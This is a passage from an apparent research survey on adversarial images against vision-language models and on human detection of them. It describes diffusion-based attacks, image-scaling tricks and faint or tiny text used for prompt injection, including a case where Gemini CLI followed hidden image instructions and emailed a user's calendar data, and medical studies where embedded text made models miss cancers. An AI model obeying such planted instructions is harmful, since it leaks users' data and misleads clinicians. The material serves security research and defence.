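
The three attacks changed the photographs in different ways. DiffAttack mostly altered edges in the background, and often smoothed textures unnaturally or damaged lettering. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed things in the background. ACA essentially produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, with the main object drawn somewhat abstractly. DiffAttack succeeded on 45% of the photographs and ACA on 43%. AdvPP succeeded on only 8%, though people rated its pictures the most realistic.

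*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a 2026 survey, cites several newer attacks of this type, including SemDiff, which optimises meaningful attributes of a picture. For VLMs, the best-known early example is AdvDiffVLM (2024). It adds small adversarial changes while the diffusion model removes noise, and controls where they go using a map of the regions that matter for the picture's label.

Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, developed a successor called Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI). It adds a moderate amount of noise to the original photograph and then removes it step by step. At each step, three forces act on the picture:

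- The diffusion model pulls it towards realistic images.
- The attacker nudges a region of it so that surrogate encoders find it similar to part of a target picture. That part is a single object at first and grows until it covers the whole target picture.
- Information saved from the original photograph keeps the result close to it.

Yao and colleagues argue for spreading the nudges over many steps. They assume that a nudge's effect on the model grows in proportion to its size, while its harm to the picture's naturalness grows with the square of its size. If ten equally effective steps replace a single large nudge, each needs a tenth of the nudge and does a hundredth of the harm, so the total harm is a tenth of what it would have been. If some steps are more effective than others, spreading the nudges is still best, but they should differ in size. In an experiment where the two methods had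 similar LPIPS scores, nudging only at the start succeeded on GPT-5 57% of the time, compared with 79% for PSI.

The researchers compared PSI with AdvDiffVLM and with attacks that had a pixel budget of 16. All were transfer attacks. Here are the results for GPT-5:

| Attack | Type of change | Success | Success without a warning | BRISQUE (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
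| AnyAttack | ε = 16 | 24.5% | 11.2% | 68.3 | 0.478 |
| M-Attack | ε = 16 | 73.8% | 54.5% | 47.7 | 0.209 |
| FOA-Attack | ε = 16 | 75.8% | 56.5% | 50.4 | 0.217 |
| AdvDiffVLM | Diffusion | 13.1% | 8.9% | 22.6 | 0.214 |
| PSI | Diffusion | 78.6% | 62.8% | 22.1 | 0.192 |

"Success without a warning" excludes answers that mention something odd, such as an overlay or a noise pattern. Such an answer may make a reader suspicious even if the picture looks fine. For example, when AnyAttack was used to make GPT-5 describe a piano as a horse, GPT-5 described a horse but also mentioned that it was overlaid.

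BRISQUE estimates a picture's quality from its pixel statistics, without the original. The two diffusion attacks score far better on it than the others, as we would expect from pictures that an image generator has cleaned up. Their LPIPS scores hardly differ from those of M-Attack and FOA-Attack. PSI's average LPIPS of 0.192 is almost three times what Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured for their attack at ε = 8, although the pictures and attacks were different. PSI's images therefore seem to contain less noise than those of the pixel-budget attacks, but they aren't especially close to the originals. Yao and colleagues report seeing no pixel-level artefacts in them, but this is weaker evidence than a test with independent viewers.

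PSI's advantage in stealth is clearer than its advantage in success. Its success rate was only 1 to 3 points higher than FOA-Attack's on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4, and 7 points higher on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it succeeded only 22% of the time. All of these models are now at least a year old. The lead was larger, 64% to 54%, on BLIP-2 with the hardened FARE encoder. FARE's developers trained it against pixel perturbations, so it makes sense that a different kind of change would get past it more often.

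Yao and colleagues also argue that natural-looking images transfer better, because surrogate and target models learned from similar photographs and should agree most about images that resemble them. They found that attacks whose images scored as more natural on an automatic measure succeeded more often on GPT-5, but those attacks also differed in other ways. When the researchers replaced PSI's diffusion model with a pixel budget of 16, success fell only from 78.6% to 75.5%, while the BRISQUE score worsened from 22 to 51. When they kept the diffusion model but removed the gradual matching of regions, success fell to 22.8% and BRISQUE stayed at 22. The diffusion model apparently accounts for most of the natural look but adds little to the success rate.

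The position of the changes probably also matters. In one example, the attacks tried to make a model detect a giraffe in a photograph of shoes. Amplifying the changes showed that M-Attack had spread giraffe-like patterns over the whole picture, including the background, whereas PSI had put them mainly on the shoes. A viewer can mistake slight mottling on a shoe for leather, but has no similar explanation for a mottled background. This also explains a failure the researchers report, in which doughnut-like shapes were noticeable because the original picture was so smooth.

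Redrawn pictures can also contain mistakes that pixel noise doesn't cause. When Yao and colleagues prompted VLMs to look for tampering, the models often flagged wrong perspective, distorted shapes or odd relationships between objects in PSI's images. Checking whether the scene makes sense might reveal these mistakes when looking for noise doesn't.

### Adding something that belongs in the scene

An attacker can also add something visible, as long as it fits the scene. The simplest addition is text, because VLMs can read. A label across the middle of a photograph may change the model's answer, but it looks like tampering, while the same words on a shop sign, a poster or a T-shirt look natural.

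*SceneTAP* (2025) automates this idea. A language model examines the scene and plans which misleading words to add, where they would be believable and how they should look. A diffusion model then draws the lettering there. The researchers also printed the lettering, placed it in real surroundings and took new photographs, which would contain no traces of editing.

This approach is stealthy only if the words fit what viewers expect, because people can read them as easily as the model can. Suppose a photograph shows a bank with a small sign that reads "Bakery". A person may notice the sign and still recognise the bank from the cash machine and the counters, while a VLM that relies too heavily on text may describe a bakery. If the sign is large and the building is otherwise ordinary, people may also think it is a bakery, and the model's mistake is then hardly a weakness specific to VLMs.

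A fair test of such an attack therefore has to ask people both whether the picture looks natural and what they think it shows.

### What each approach keeps and gives up

| Approach | What it preserves | What it gives up | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in textured areas | Smooth areas, colours and layout | Pictures with little texture offer few places to hide changes, and strong edges may show traces | Classifiers; related attacks that choose pixels or regions by influence, on VLMs |
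| Limit on colour difference or LPIPS | Overall appearance, as far as the metric can judge it | A fixed pixel limit, and stealth wherever the metric and the eye disagree | Classifiers |
| Changes to certain levels of detail | Lighting and large shapes | Precise control of the answer, and probably resistance to blurring and compression | VLMs |
| Recolouring | Shapes and layout | The original colours, and with them the correct answers to questions about colour | Classifiers |
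| Redrawing with a diffusion model | Realistic texture and, usually, the main subject | Fine detail, lettering and sometimes believable geometry | Classifiers and VLMs |
| Visible additions that fit the scene | Everything outside the addition | Any chance of passing a side-by-side comparison | VLMs |

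## When the person and the model do not receive the same picture

The attacks described so far can work even if the model receives the same pixels that a person sees. But many systems change a picture before passing it to the model, and attackers can use that step to show the model a different picture from the one the person sees. Even when both get the same pixels, attackers can include faint or tiny text that a person overlooks but the model may read. Neither approach requires finding a weakness in the image encoder.

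### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined nine popular image models, all of which required a fixed input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. Most photographs are much larger, so a program has to shrink them first.

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. To shrink a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, it keeps one pixel from each 4-by-4 block, or 50,176 of the original 802,816. The discarded pixels make up most of what a person sees but have no effect on what the model receives. If the kept pixels belong to a different picture, the model receives that picture.

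Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out when this is possible. If each side of the picture becomes β times shorter, and the method reads an area σ pixels wide for each new pixel, the share of the original pixels that count is at most

σ² / β²

The table applies this formula to methods in OpenCV and TensorFlow, two software libraries the researchers examined. A share can't exceed 100%, even where the formula gives a larger number.

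| Method | Width read (σ) | Share that counts, β = 4 | Share that counts, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Area averaging | β | 100% | 100% |

The smaller the share, the easier it is to hide a second picture. Quiring and colleagues showed 36 people altered images and asked whether they could see the original subject, the hidden one or an unrelated one. With the OpenCV and TensorFlow methods, people missed the hidden subject in most images once β was above 5. But they always spotted it in images made for the bilinear and bicubic methods of a third library, Pillow, which read a wider area the more they shrink a picture.

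People in this test were asked what the images showed, not whether they looked edited. Someone who noticed strange dots but recognised only a cat would have counted as fooled. The results are therefore better evidence that people still name the original content than that they notice nothing wrong.

### From image classifiers to AI products

In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, people see a sheep in a picture that Baidu's image service labelled "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The picture that reaches the service's model does show a wolf, so the label isn't really a mistake, and a model that resisted small perturbations perfectly would still label it a wolf. Xiao and colleagues also reported successful attacks on services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent.

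*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes the reverse case, in which people might see forbidden content in a picture that an automatic filter has passed as harmless.

Konrad Rieck, who worked on the study with Quiring, said in a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) described successful tests on several AI products, including Google's Gemini web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark. In these tests, the smaller picture contained written instructions for the model. Planting instructions in material a model will read is called prompt injection.

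In one test, a user gave an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini that runs in a command-line window. The model followed the hidden instructions and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack worked partly because the settings let the model use connected tools without asking for confirmation. Vertex AI Studio, another product, showed the user the full-size picture but sent the model the reduced one, so the user could not notice the difference. Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack in these products but did not report how often it succeeded.

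*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a picture has to shrink before models read text hidden in it. The researchers made 300 pictures containing text that models were meant to miss at 512 by 512 pixels but read in a much smaller copy. On four commercial VLMs, this worked on average 59% of the time when the copy was 64 by 64 pixels, 18% at 128 by 128, 7% at 224 by 224 and 6% at 336 by 336, so the effect was mostly limited to thumbnails. When the researchers put the pictures on web pages that AI agents were using, the agents acted on the hidden instructions only about 4% of the time.

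These results don't show whether people would overlook the text. Success depended on the models failing to read it at full size, and Zhao and colleagues say they make no claim about people. Someone who saw a thumbnail, or stood far from the screen, might read the words too.

### Making reduction safer

Area averaging removes the advantage of controlling a few pixels. Each new pixel is the plain average of its block, so with β = 4, changing one of the 16 pixels by the full 255 steps moves the average by only about 16. To move it by 80, an attacker would have to change the block's pixels by 80 on average, which people would easily see.

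Quiring and colleagues tested this defence with attacks designed to beat it. The attacks always made the classifier give the wrong label the attacker wanted, but they largely overwrote the original picture. The average PSNR was below 9 dB, and the hidden picture was visible in every image. Area averaging can blur detail that a model needs. It is also slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, but the extra time is small compared with running a large network.

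If a system must keep a vulnerable method, a filter can first replace every pixel the method will read with the median of its neighbours. In the study, the filter stopped all the standard attacks, restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of attacked pictures, and left the answer unchanged for about 99% of clean ones. Attackers who knew about the filter had to change so much of the picture that people usually noticed.

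Developers can also look for signs of tampering in images. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, report reliably detecting attacks that replace the whole scaled-down picture, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

These defences don't protect the model itself. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) found most scaling defences ineffective against attackers who exploit the scaling step and the model's own weaknesses together. This is consistent with the earlier results, because averaging can stop someone from swapping a sheep for a wolf, but a small perturbation may survive averaging and still fool the model.

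Averaging may also do little against the pictures that Zhao and colleagues made. They shrank the pictures with Lanczos scaling, which computes each new pixel from a wide area of the original, and found that general-purpose image transformations gave little protection. Their defence, ScaleGuard, checks whether a picture's meaning stays the same at several sizes. It cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% when the attacker had adapted to it once. It didn't reject any of the matching clean pictures.

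Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a system has to change a picture, it should show the user the version that the model receives. This would expose a hidden wolf whatever scaling method the system used, but only if someone looks. An agent that collects pictures from websites by itself may have nobody watching, so Trail of Bits considers it more important that text in a picture never triggers a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

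### Text that people overlook and models read

A preview is less useful when the person and the model already receive the same pixels. A person views the screen from some distance, perhaps with glare, and focuses on the subject of the picture. A VLM processes the pixel values of the whole image, so it may read faint text in a corner as easily as a caption.

Text can also be too small for models, which need enough pixels to make out the letters. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four VLMs 1,024-by-1,024-pixel pictures containing text. The models rarely acted on 6-pixel type and began to read text reliably at about 8 to 10 pixels. On the desktop monitor described earlier, lowercase letters in 10-pixel type would be about 7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) tall, slightly more than the 5 that a person with normal sight can read. A person who noticed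 the text could therefore read it with the picture at full size, but not if the screen showed the picture at a quarter of its width.

In later work at Cisco, published as *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026), some VLMs followed text too degraded for people to read, according to SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes*.

In July 2026, IT-Online reported that the security company DeepKeep had used images in public code repositories to give hidden instructions to models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. DeepKeep described some of the text as white on white, but the two shades must have differed slightly, since a model can't read text whose pixels exactly match the background. It also described slanted text that models could read but scanning software couldn't. In its main example, a developer asked for a simple information page,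 and the model also added a login system that gave the attacker access. The article gives no success rates, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Hidden instructions in medical images

The most detailed evidence on faint and small text comes from medicine. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues asked four VLMs to describe images from 18 patients, all with a clearly visible and confirmed cancer. There were three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and skin photography. They added an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy.

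The instruction appeared in the user's prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. Instructions in images were easy to see, low in contrast or in small type. The researchers made 594 attacks, and a doctor judged whether each answer missed the cancer.

| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
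| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The last column mixes hidden instructions with obvious ones, so it doesn't show how well hiding the instructions worked. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, low-contrast and small text did about as much harm as obvious text. For the two Claude models, low contrast removed much of the effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate was 58% with obvious text and 33% with low-contrast text, while Claude 3 Opus's fell from 69% to 14%. That 14% is lower than Opus's rate without any instruction, so it probably couldn't read the faint text or didn't act on it.

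Adding a reminder to behave ethically cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but it didn't help the other models. Asking a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer didn't reliably help either. All four models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models would follow such instructions.

Clusmann and colleagues write that the hidden text is "non-obvious to human observers", but they report no test of this with clinicians or anyone else. The low-contrast text had a pixel value of 23 on a background of 6. The formula in web accessibility guidelines, which allows for some reflected light, gives a contrast of about 1.1 to 1, below the guidelines' minimum of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. Most people in a bright office would probably miss the text. But on a standard screen the letters emit nearly five times as much light as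 the background, so a radiologist in a darkened reading room might see them. Finding out would require a viewing test with both altered and clean scans.

A related study on surgical video suggests that disguising text often makes it less effective. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs ten clips of bleeding with text that denied it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the bleeding 100% of the time without the text, 77% with a plain overlay, 87% with small red text, and 93% with text styled like a device's display. For OpenAI's o4-mini, however, the device-style text lowered accuracy from 80% to 50%, as much as the plain overlay did. The test used only ten clips, so small differences between these figures are weak evidence.

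### Whether these changes count as perturbations

The usual measures of perturbation describe scaling attacks and faint text poorly, even though both perturb the image by changing its pixel values.

Suppose a scaling attack changes 1 pixel in 16 by 80 steps. Over the full-size picture, the RMSE is 20 and the PSNR is 22 dB, both worse than any change within a budget of ε = 16 could produce. After nearest-neighbour reduction, every pixel differs by 80 steps and the PSNR falls to 10 dB. We can't tell from the scores at either size whether the model now identifies the picture as a wolf.

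Faint text scores much better. If letters 17 steps brighter than their background cover 1% of a picture, the PSNR is about 43 dB, and a perturbation budget of 17 steps would allow the change. But a person who finds a line telling the model to report a healthy liver will immediately recognize the attack, whereas an ordinary perturbation would mean nothing to them.

The claims about going unnoticed fit faint text fairly well. Someone comparing the altered scan with the original, or a warned checker who raises the contrast, would probably find the words. A busy clinician might miss them and would still see the tumour. An attacker may need only those last two things to be true, and none of these studies tested either.

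With a scaling attack, all five claims could be true of the full-size picture while the model received a completely different image. Researchers running a viewing test therefore have to specify which version participants saw. If participants saw only the upload, the test shows whether the attack is well hidden from users, but not whether users would notice it in a preview of the model's input.

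## Whether people can spot the altered images

People who are asked to look for altered images find many of them. How many they find depends on the attack and on how researchers ask the question. In the largest study, SCOOTER, people rated images that had fooled a classifier. Most of the evidence here on images made to fool VLMs comes from two much smaller studies by the team that developed M-Attack-V2.

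### How SCOOTER tested people

Fazlija and colleagues recruited 346 people through the online platform Prolific. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, all altered by the same attack, in random order. The scale had five points, from "definitely modified" (−2) through "unsure" (0) to "definitely real" (+2). The software drew each person's pictures at random from a pool of 2,966 photographs and their altered versions. On average, fewer than one of a person's 50 altered pictures had its original among the 50 real ones, so people had to judge each picture on its own.

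Before the ratings began, everyone had to pass two tests:

- **Colour vision.** People looked at five pictures made of coloured dots and named the digit in each, or said that there was none. One mistake disqualified them.
- **Understanding the task.** People saw six pairs of pictures, each with one edited photograph, and had to find the edited one in at least five. The researchers made these edits by hand, so nobody could practise on the traces of a particular attack.

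The ratings included six attention checks. Three were badly corrupted pictures, and three were pictures with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks.

The first experiment used ratings from 74 of the 128 people invited. Of the others, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 dropped out or had technical problems. Everyone had already told Prolific that they weren't colour-blind. Many of the 17 failed the colour test because they never chose "I don't see a digit", which suggests carelessness more than poor colour vision.

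The people who remained were probably more careful than the average internet user, and better at noticing odd colours. But the comprehension test made little difference. In the experiment on the recolouring attack cAdv, the researchers also let seven people continue after getting only four pairs right. Including their ratings would have changed the averages by less than 0.03.

Participants also knew what to look for. The advertisement included the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and the instructions showed examples of filters, noise, odd colours and oversharp edges. People who rated more pictures correctly could climb a leaderboard. SCOOTER therefore measures how well people detect altered images when they are warned and motivated, which is a demanding test for an attack.

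### Showing that two averages are close

As described earlier, a non-significant difference doesn't show that people rate altered and real pictures almost equally, so Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test. Their procedure consists of two one-sided tests. If D is the average rating of real pictures minus that of altered ones, the researchers have to reject two claims:

- D is below −0.2, so people find the altered pictures clearly more real.
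- D is above +0.2, so people find the real pictures clearly more real.

If SE is the standard error of D (roughly, how far the measured gap would typically stray from the true one by chance), then both (D + 0.2)/SE and (0.2 − D)/SE must exceed about 1.65 for the usual 5% significance level. Three invented studies show how this differs from an ordinary test:

| Invented study | Measured gap D | Standard error | Does an ordinary test find a difference? | Does the attack pass the equivalence test? |
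|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few people | 0.30 | 0.20 | No | No |
| Many people | 0.05 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| Very many people | 0.10 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |

The attack in the top row has a difference larger than the margin, but its designers could still report "no significant difference". The difference in the bottom row is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

The margin of 0.2 comes from a simulation. For each of the first three experiments, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and calculated each group's average rating of the real photographs. The averages varied most in the first experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11, but even there they stayed within 0.19 of the overall average of 0.92, which is inside the 0.2 margin.

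This convention is reasonable, but it is based on how much averages vary by chance, not on how large a difference would matter. The simulation also understates that variation. Any two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share at least 39 members, so their averages differ less than those of two newly recruited groups would.

### How real the pictures looked

None of the six recolouring and diffusion attacks came near the margin. Neither did GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack that Fazlija and colleagues tested later with 50 more people. It has no pixel limit but is designed to change each picture as little as possible.

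| Attack | Type | People | Average, altered | Average, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Recolouring | 74 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 61 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolouring | 61 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Transfer | 50 | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

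Even the smallest gap is five times the 0.2 margin, so the result doesn't depend on that exact choice. People rated the NCF and cAdv pictures close to "definitely modified". The AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA pictures averaged about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified".

Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that people see a difference, because a study that is too small can also fail. Here, though, the p-values are strong evidence that the gap is larger than the 0.2 margin. For GA-DMI-FSA, the p-value for rejecting a gap above 0.2 was 0.99985, so the p-value for rejecting a gap of 0.2 or less is 1 − 0.99985, or 0.00015. For the other six attacks, the p-value from the equivalence test rounds to 1.000, so the evidence is at least as strong.

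An attack could fail the equivalence test even if people rated its pictures exactly as real as photographs. With identical ratings, passing would require a standard error below about 0.12, but the two p-values published for GA-DMI-FSA imply one of roughly 0.2. One likely reason for the large error is that the attack produced only 108 successful pictures, so the quirks of individual pictures mattered more. Proving equivalence may take more pictures and more people than this study had.

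### When fakes make real photographs look doubtful

People rated real photographs lower when the altered ones were harder to spot. The real photographs all came from the same collection, but their average rating was between 0.92 and 1.03 in the experiments on SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, compared with 0.72 for ACA and 0.59 for AdvPP. People also spent more than 8 seconds per picture in the ACA and AdvPP experiments, compared with about 6 in the others. They apparently examined every picture more closely when the altered ones had no obvious signs of alteration, and began to doubt the real photographs too.

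The average rating for altered pictures can mislead on its own. SemAdv's pictures have a slightly higher average than ACA's, but the gap between altered pictures and real photographs is smaller for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues judged the two methods about equally successful. They also warn against reading much into small differences, because people rate pictures relative to the others they see.

Dividing the gap by the typical spread of the ratings gives a number similar to d′, the measure of sensitivity. For cAdv, the standard deviation was 0.83 for altered pictures and 1.23 for real ones, so the gap is about 2.5 standard deviations. An observer with a d′ of 2.5 and no bias towards either answer would answer correctly about 89% of the time. The comparison is rough because a five-point scale squeezes together ratings near its ends.

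### Fooling people and fooling models

NCF fooled the classifier most often, and people found its images the least convincing. AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA looked the most real but rarely fooled the classifier. Seven attacks are too few to establish a general rule, so Fazlija and colleagues also looked at individual pictures from the first six. They showed each altered picture to four more classifiers and compared the number it fooled with the picture's average rating.

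The rank correlation between how real a picture looked and how many classifiers it fooled ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv, where 0 means no relationship. DiffAttack's pictures looked slightly less real if they fooled more classifiers, but the link was weak, and for the other attacks there was almost none. Many pictures had only one or two ratings, so noise may hide part of the relationship. Still, there is little sign that a picture has to look more suspicious to fool more models.

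All these pictures were made to fool a hardened version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, rather than a VLM. Fazlija and colleagues chose photographs that the classifier labeled correctly with high confidence and that showed only one kind of object it was trained to recognize. An attacker had to change such a photograph a lot to make this classifier mislabel it.

On the other hand, the attacks had an easy goal, because any wrong label counted as a success. Making a VLM describe a particular scene is much harder, and the pictures might look worse as a result. The ratings are good evidence that these methods don't guarantee a natural look, but we can't infer much from them about how real a picture would look if someone used a similar method against a current VLM.

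Participants also saw only pictures that had fooled the classifier. AdvPP succeeded on about 8% of the photographs and GA-DMI-FSA on about 4%. These successes may have come from photographs that needed only a small change, in which case the ratings make both attacks look better than they are.

### Noise made to fool VLMs

Zhao and colleagues tested whether people could spot pictures that M-Attack-V2 had altered to make VLMs describe something else. They showed participants 50 pictures in random order, 25 altered and 25 clean, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". They ran the test at ε = 16 and ε = 8 and report averages over 10 groups of people, but don't give the group sizes.

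At ε = 16, people called 42% of the altered pictures perturbed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% pass a human check even when people know to look for changes. But people hardly ever used the label "perturbed" for clean pictures either, which they called clean 98% of the time. Subtracting the two positions on the normal curve gives their sensitivity:

- ε = 16: d′ = z(0.42) − z(0.02) = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85
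- ε = 8: d′ = z(0.274) − z(0.069) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88

| | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures called perturbed | 42% | 27.4% |
| Clean pictures called clean | 98% | 93.1% |
| All pictures labelled correctly | 70% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.85 | 0.88 |
| Correct labels from an unbiased observer with this d′ | 82% | 67% |

At both budgets, people were reluctant to call a picture perturbed. Half of the pictures were altered, but people gave that answer for only 22% of all pictures at ε = 16 and 17% at ε = 8. Their criterion was more than one standard deviation (the unit of d′) above the neutral midpoint. Perhaps they expected fewer altered pictures, or thought "perturbed" meant obviously noisy.

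The 58% that "passed" at ε = 16 therefore partly reflects people's caution about flagging pictures. If the same people had used a neutral criterion, only about 18% of the altered pictures would have passed, but they would also have flagged about 18% of the clean ones. If they saw an altered and a clean picture side by side, they could be expected to pick the altered one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. At ε = 8, the changes were much harder to see, and they could be expected to pick correctly 73% of the time.

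People also wrongly flagged more than three times as many clean pictures at ε = 8 as at ε = 16. Something similar happened with AdvPP in SCOOTER, where subtler changes made people less sure of the real photographs.

### How firm the d′ values are

At ε = 16, d′ depends heavily on very few false alarms. Each person saw 25 clean pictures, so a false-alarm rate of 2% is one mistake for every two people. If the true rate were 1%, d′ would be 2.1; at 4%, it would be 1.5. Even 1.5 is well above the 0.88 for ε = 8, so people clearly detected the larger changes better, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

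The calculation also assumes the same spread of impressions for altered and clean pictures, but the ratings of cAdv pictures in SCOOTER suggest that the two can differ. Suppose the spread for altered pictures is s times the spread for clean ones. The distance between the two averages, measured in the spread for clean pictures, is then

- 2.05 − 0.20 s at ε = 16
- 1.48 − 0.60 s at ε = 8

Varying s from 0.7 to 1.3 hardly changes the distance at ε = 16, where it stays between 1.8 and 1.9, but changes it moderately at ε = 8, where it ranges from 0.7 to 1.1.

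The rates are also averages over many people, who may have set different criteria. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 2. One is neutral, with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other is cautious, with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms. Their average rates are 67% and 9%, which give a d′ of about 1.8. Pooling people tends to understate their sensitivity, so the typical participant may have seen the changes slightly better than the table suggests.

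### Why another study found far more at the same budget

In the survey of bird photographs described earlier, people flagged more than 80% of the pictures at ε = 8, about three times the share in Zhao and colleagues' test. Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap.

The people in the bird survey had learned from examples that even very faint grain counted as an alteration, which probably made them quicker to say "altered". Seeing several versions of each photograph may also have helped them. The perturbations also differed. M-Attack-V2 leaves part of its perturbation budget unused, and an attack that used all of it would be easier to see.

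At the same ε of 8, people may therefore flag about 27% of the altered pictures or more than 80%, depending on the instructions, the pictures and the attack.

### Picking the worst half

Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks with each other, all at ε = 16. They showed 10 people 40 perturbed pictures, 10 from each attack, but told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

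| Attack | Average change per pixel value | Share of its pictures that people picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | about 14 steps | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | about 15 steps | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | about 10 steps | 32% |
| M-Attack | about 8 steps | 30% |

Everyone had to pick 20 of the 40 pictures, so the four percentages average 50% however visible the changes were. They measure how noticeable each attack was relative to the other three, not how often people detected it. Someone who saw noise in every picture would still have had to leave out 20, and someone who saw none would have picked about half of each attack's pictures by chance. If Zhao and colleagues had replaced AnyAttack with a subtler attack, the shares for the other three would have gone up even with the same pictures. The results therefore don't show that people miss about 70% of M-Attack-V2's pictures, and the 32% here isn't comparable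 with the 42% from the test with clean pictures.

The results are still useful for ranking the attacks. People clearly found AnyAttack's pictures the most suspicious, although SSA-CWA changes pixel values slightly more. This fits the earlier point that the size of a change is a poor guide to its visibility. LPIPS was better at identifying the most suspicious attack. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, AnyAttack's LPIPS score was more than twice M-Attack's.

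Participants picked M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 images almost equally often, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that M-Attack-V2's slightly larger changes don't make it easier for people to spot. That is plausible, but a study of ten people is too small to establish it. The share picked varied across participants, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for M-Attack and 8 for M-Attack-V2. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from M-Attack-V2 being picked 7 points less often than M-Attack to 11 points more often. As with SCOOTER, showing that the two are equally visible would take an equivalence test and many more participants.

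### Smaller changes and easier questions

The lowest detection rate comes from a different use of perturbations. The method in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* adds noise to photographs of a person so that an image generator trained on them produces poor likenesses. In its three-choice test at ε = 4, people were right 35% of the time, hardly better than guessing, with a d′ below 0.1. The d′ of 0.88 from Zhao and colleagues' test at ε = 8 would correspond to about 60% correct in a three-choice test.

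A result this close to guessing, like a non-significant difference, doesn't by itself show that people can't spot the altered images. Researchers would need about 250 independent choices to rule out a true rate of 40% or more after observing 35%. Repeated choices by the same few people count for less because they aren't independent.

The pictures may also have changed by much less than the budget allowed. For the stronger version of the method, the paper reports a PSNR of about 60 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of a quarter of a step. Changes spread evenly over a budget of 4 would give about 40 dB. A value of 60 is surprisingly high for this kind of attack and hard to reconcile with the reported SSIM of 0.986, so it may be a mistake. If it is correct, the noise in the viewing test was far fainter than a budget of ε = 4 allows, and people's failure to find it is weak evidence about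 other attacks with that budget. When the researchers themselves zoomed in on pictures made with larger budgets, they began to see the noise once ε exceeded 8.

Some older studies set easier tasks. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, participants only had to read altered digits, and in Göpfert and colleagues' study, they could compare each altered picture with its original. Because the tasks differ so much, the results can't be used to rank how visible the changes were, even when the papers all use the word "imperceptible".

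### People who aren't looking for changes

Participants in SCOOTER and in both of Zhao and colleagues' studies knew they were looking for altered pictures. Most people looking at pictures online aren't checking for alterations and would probably notice less, but these studies can't show how much less.

Altered pictures are also far rarer in ordinary life than in these experiments, where at least half of the pictures were altered. If 1 picture in 1,000 were altered, a set of 100,000 would contain 100 altered pictures. A checker who performed like the people in Zhao and colleagues' test at ε = 16 would flag 42 of them, but would also flag about 2,000 clean pictures. Only about 2% of the flagged pictures would be altered. At ε = 8, that share would be 0.4%.

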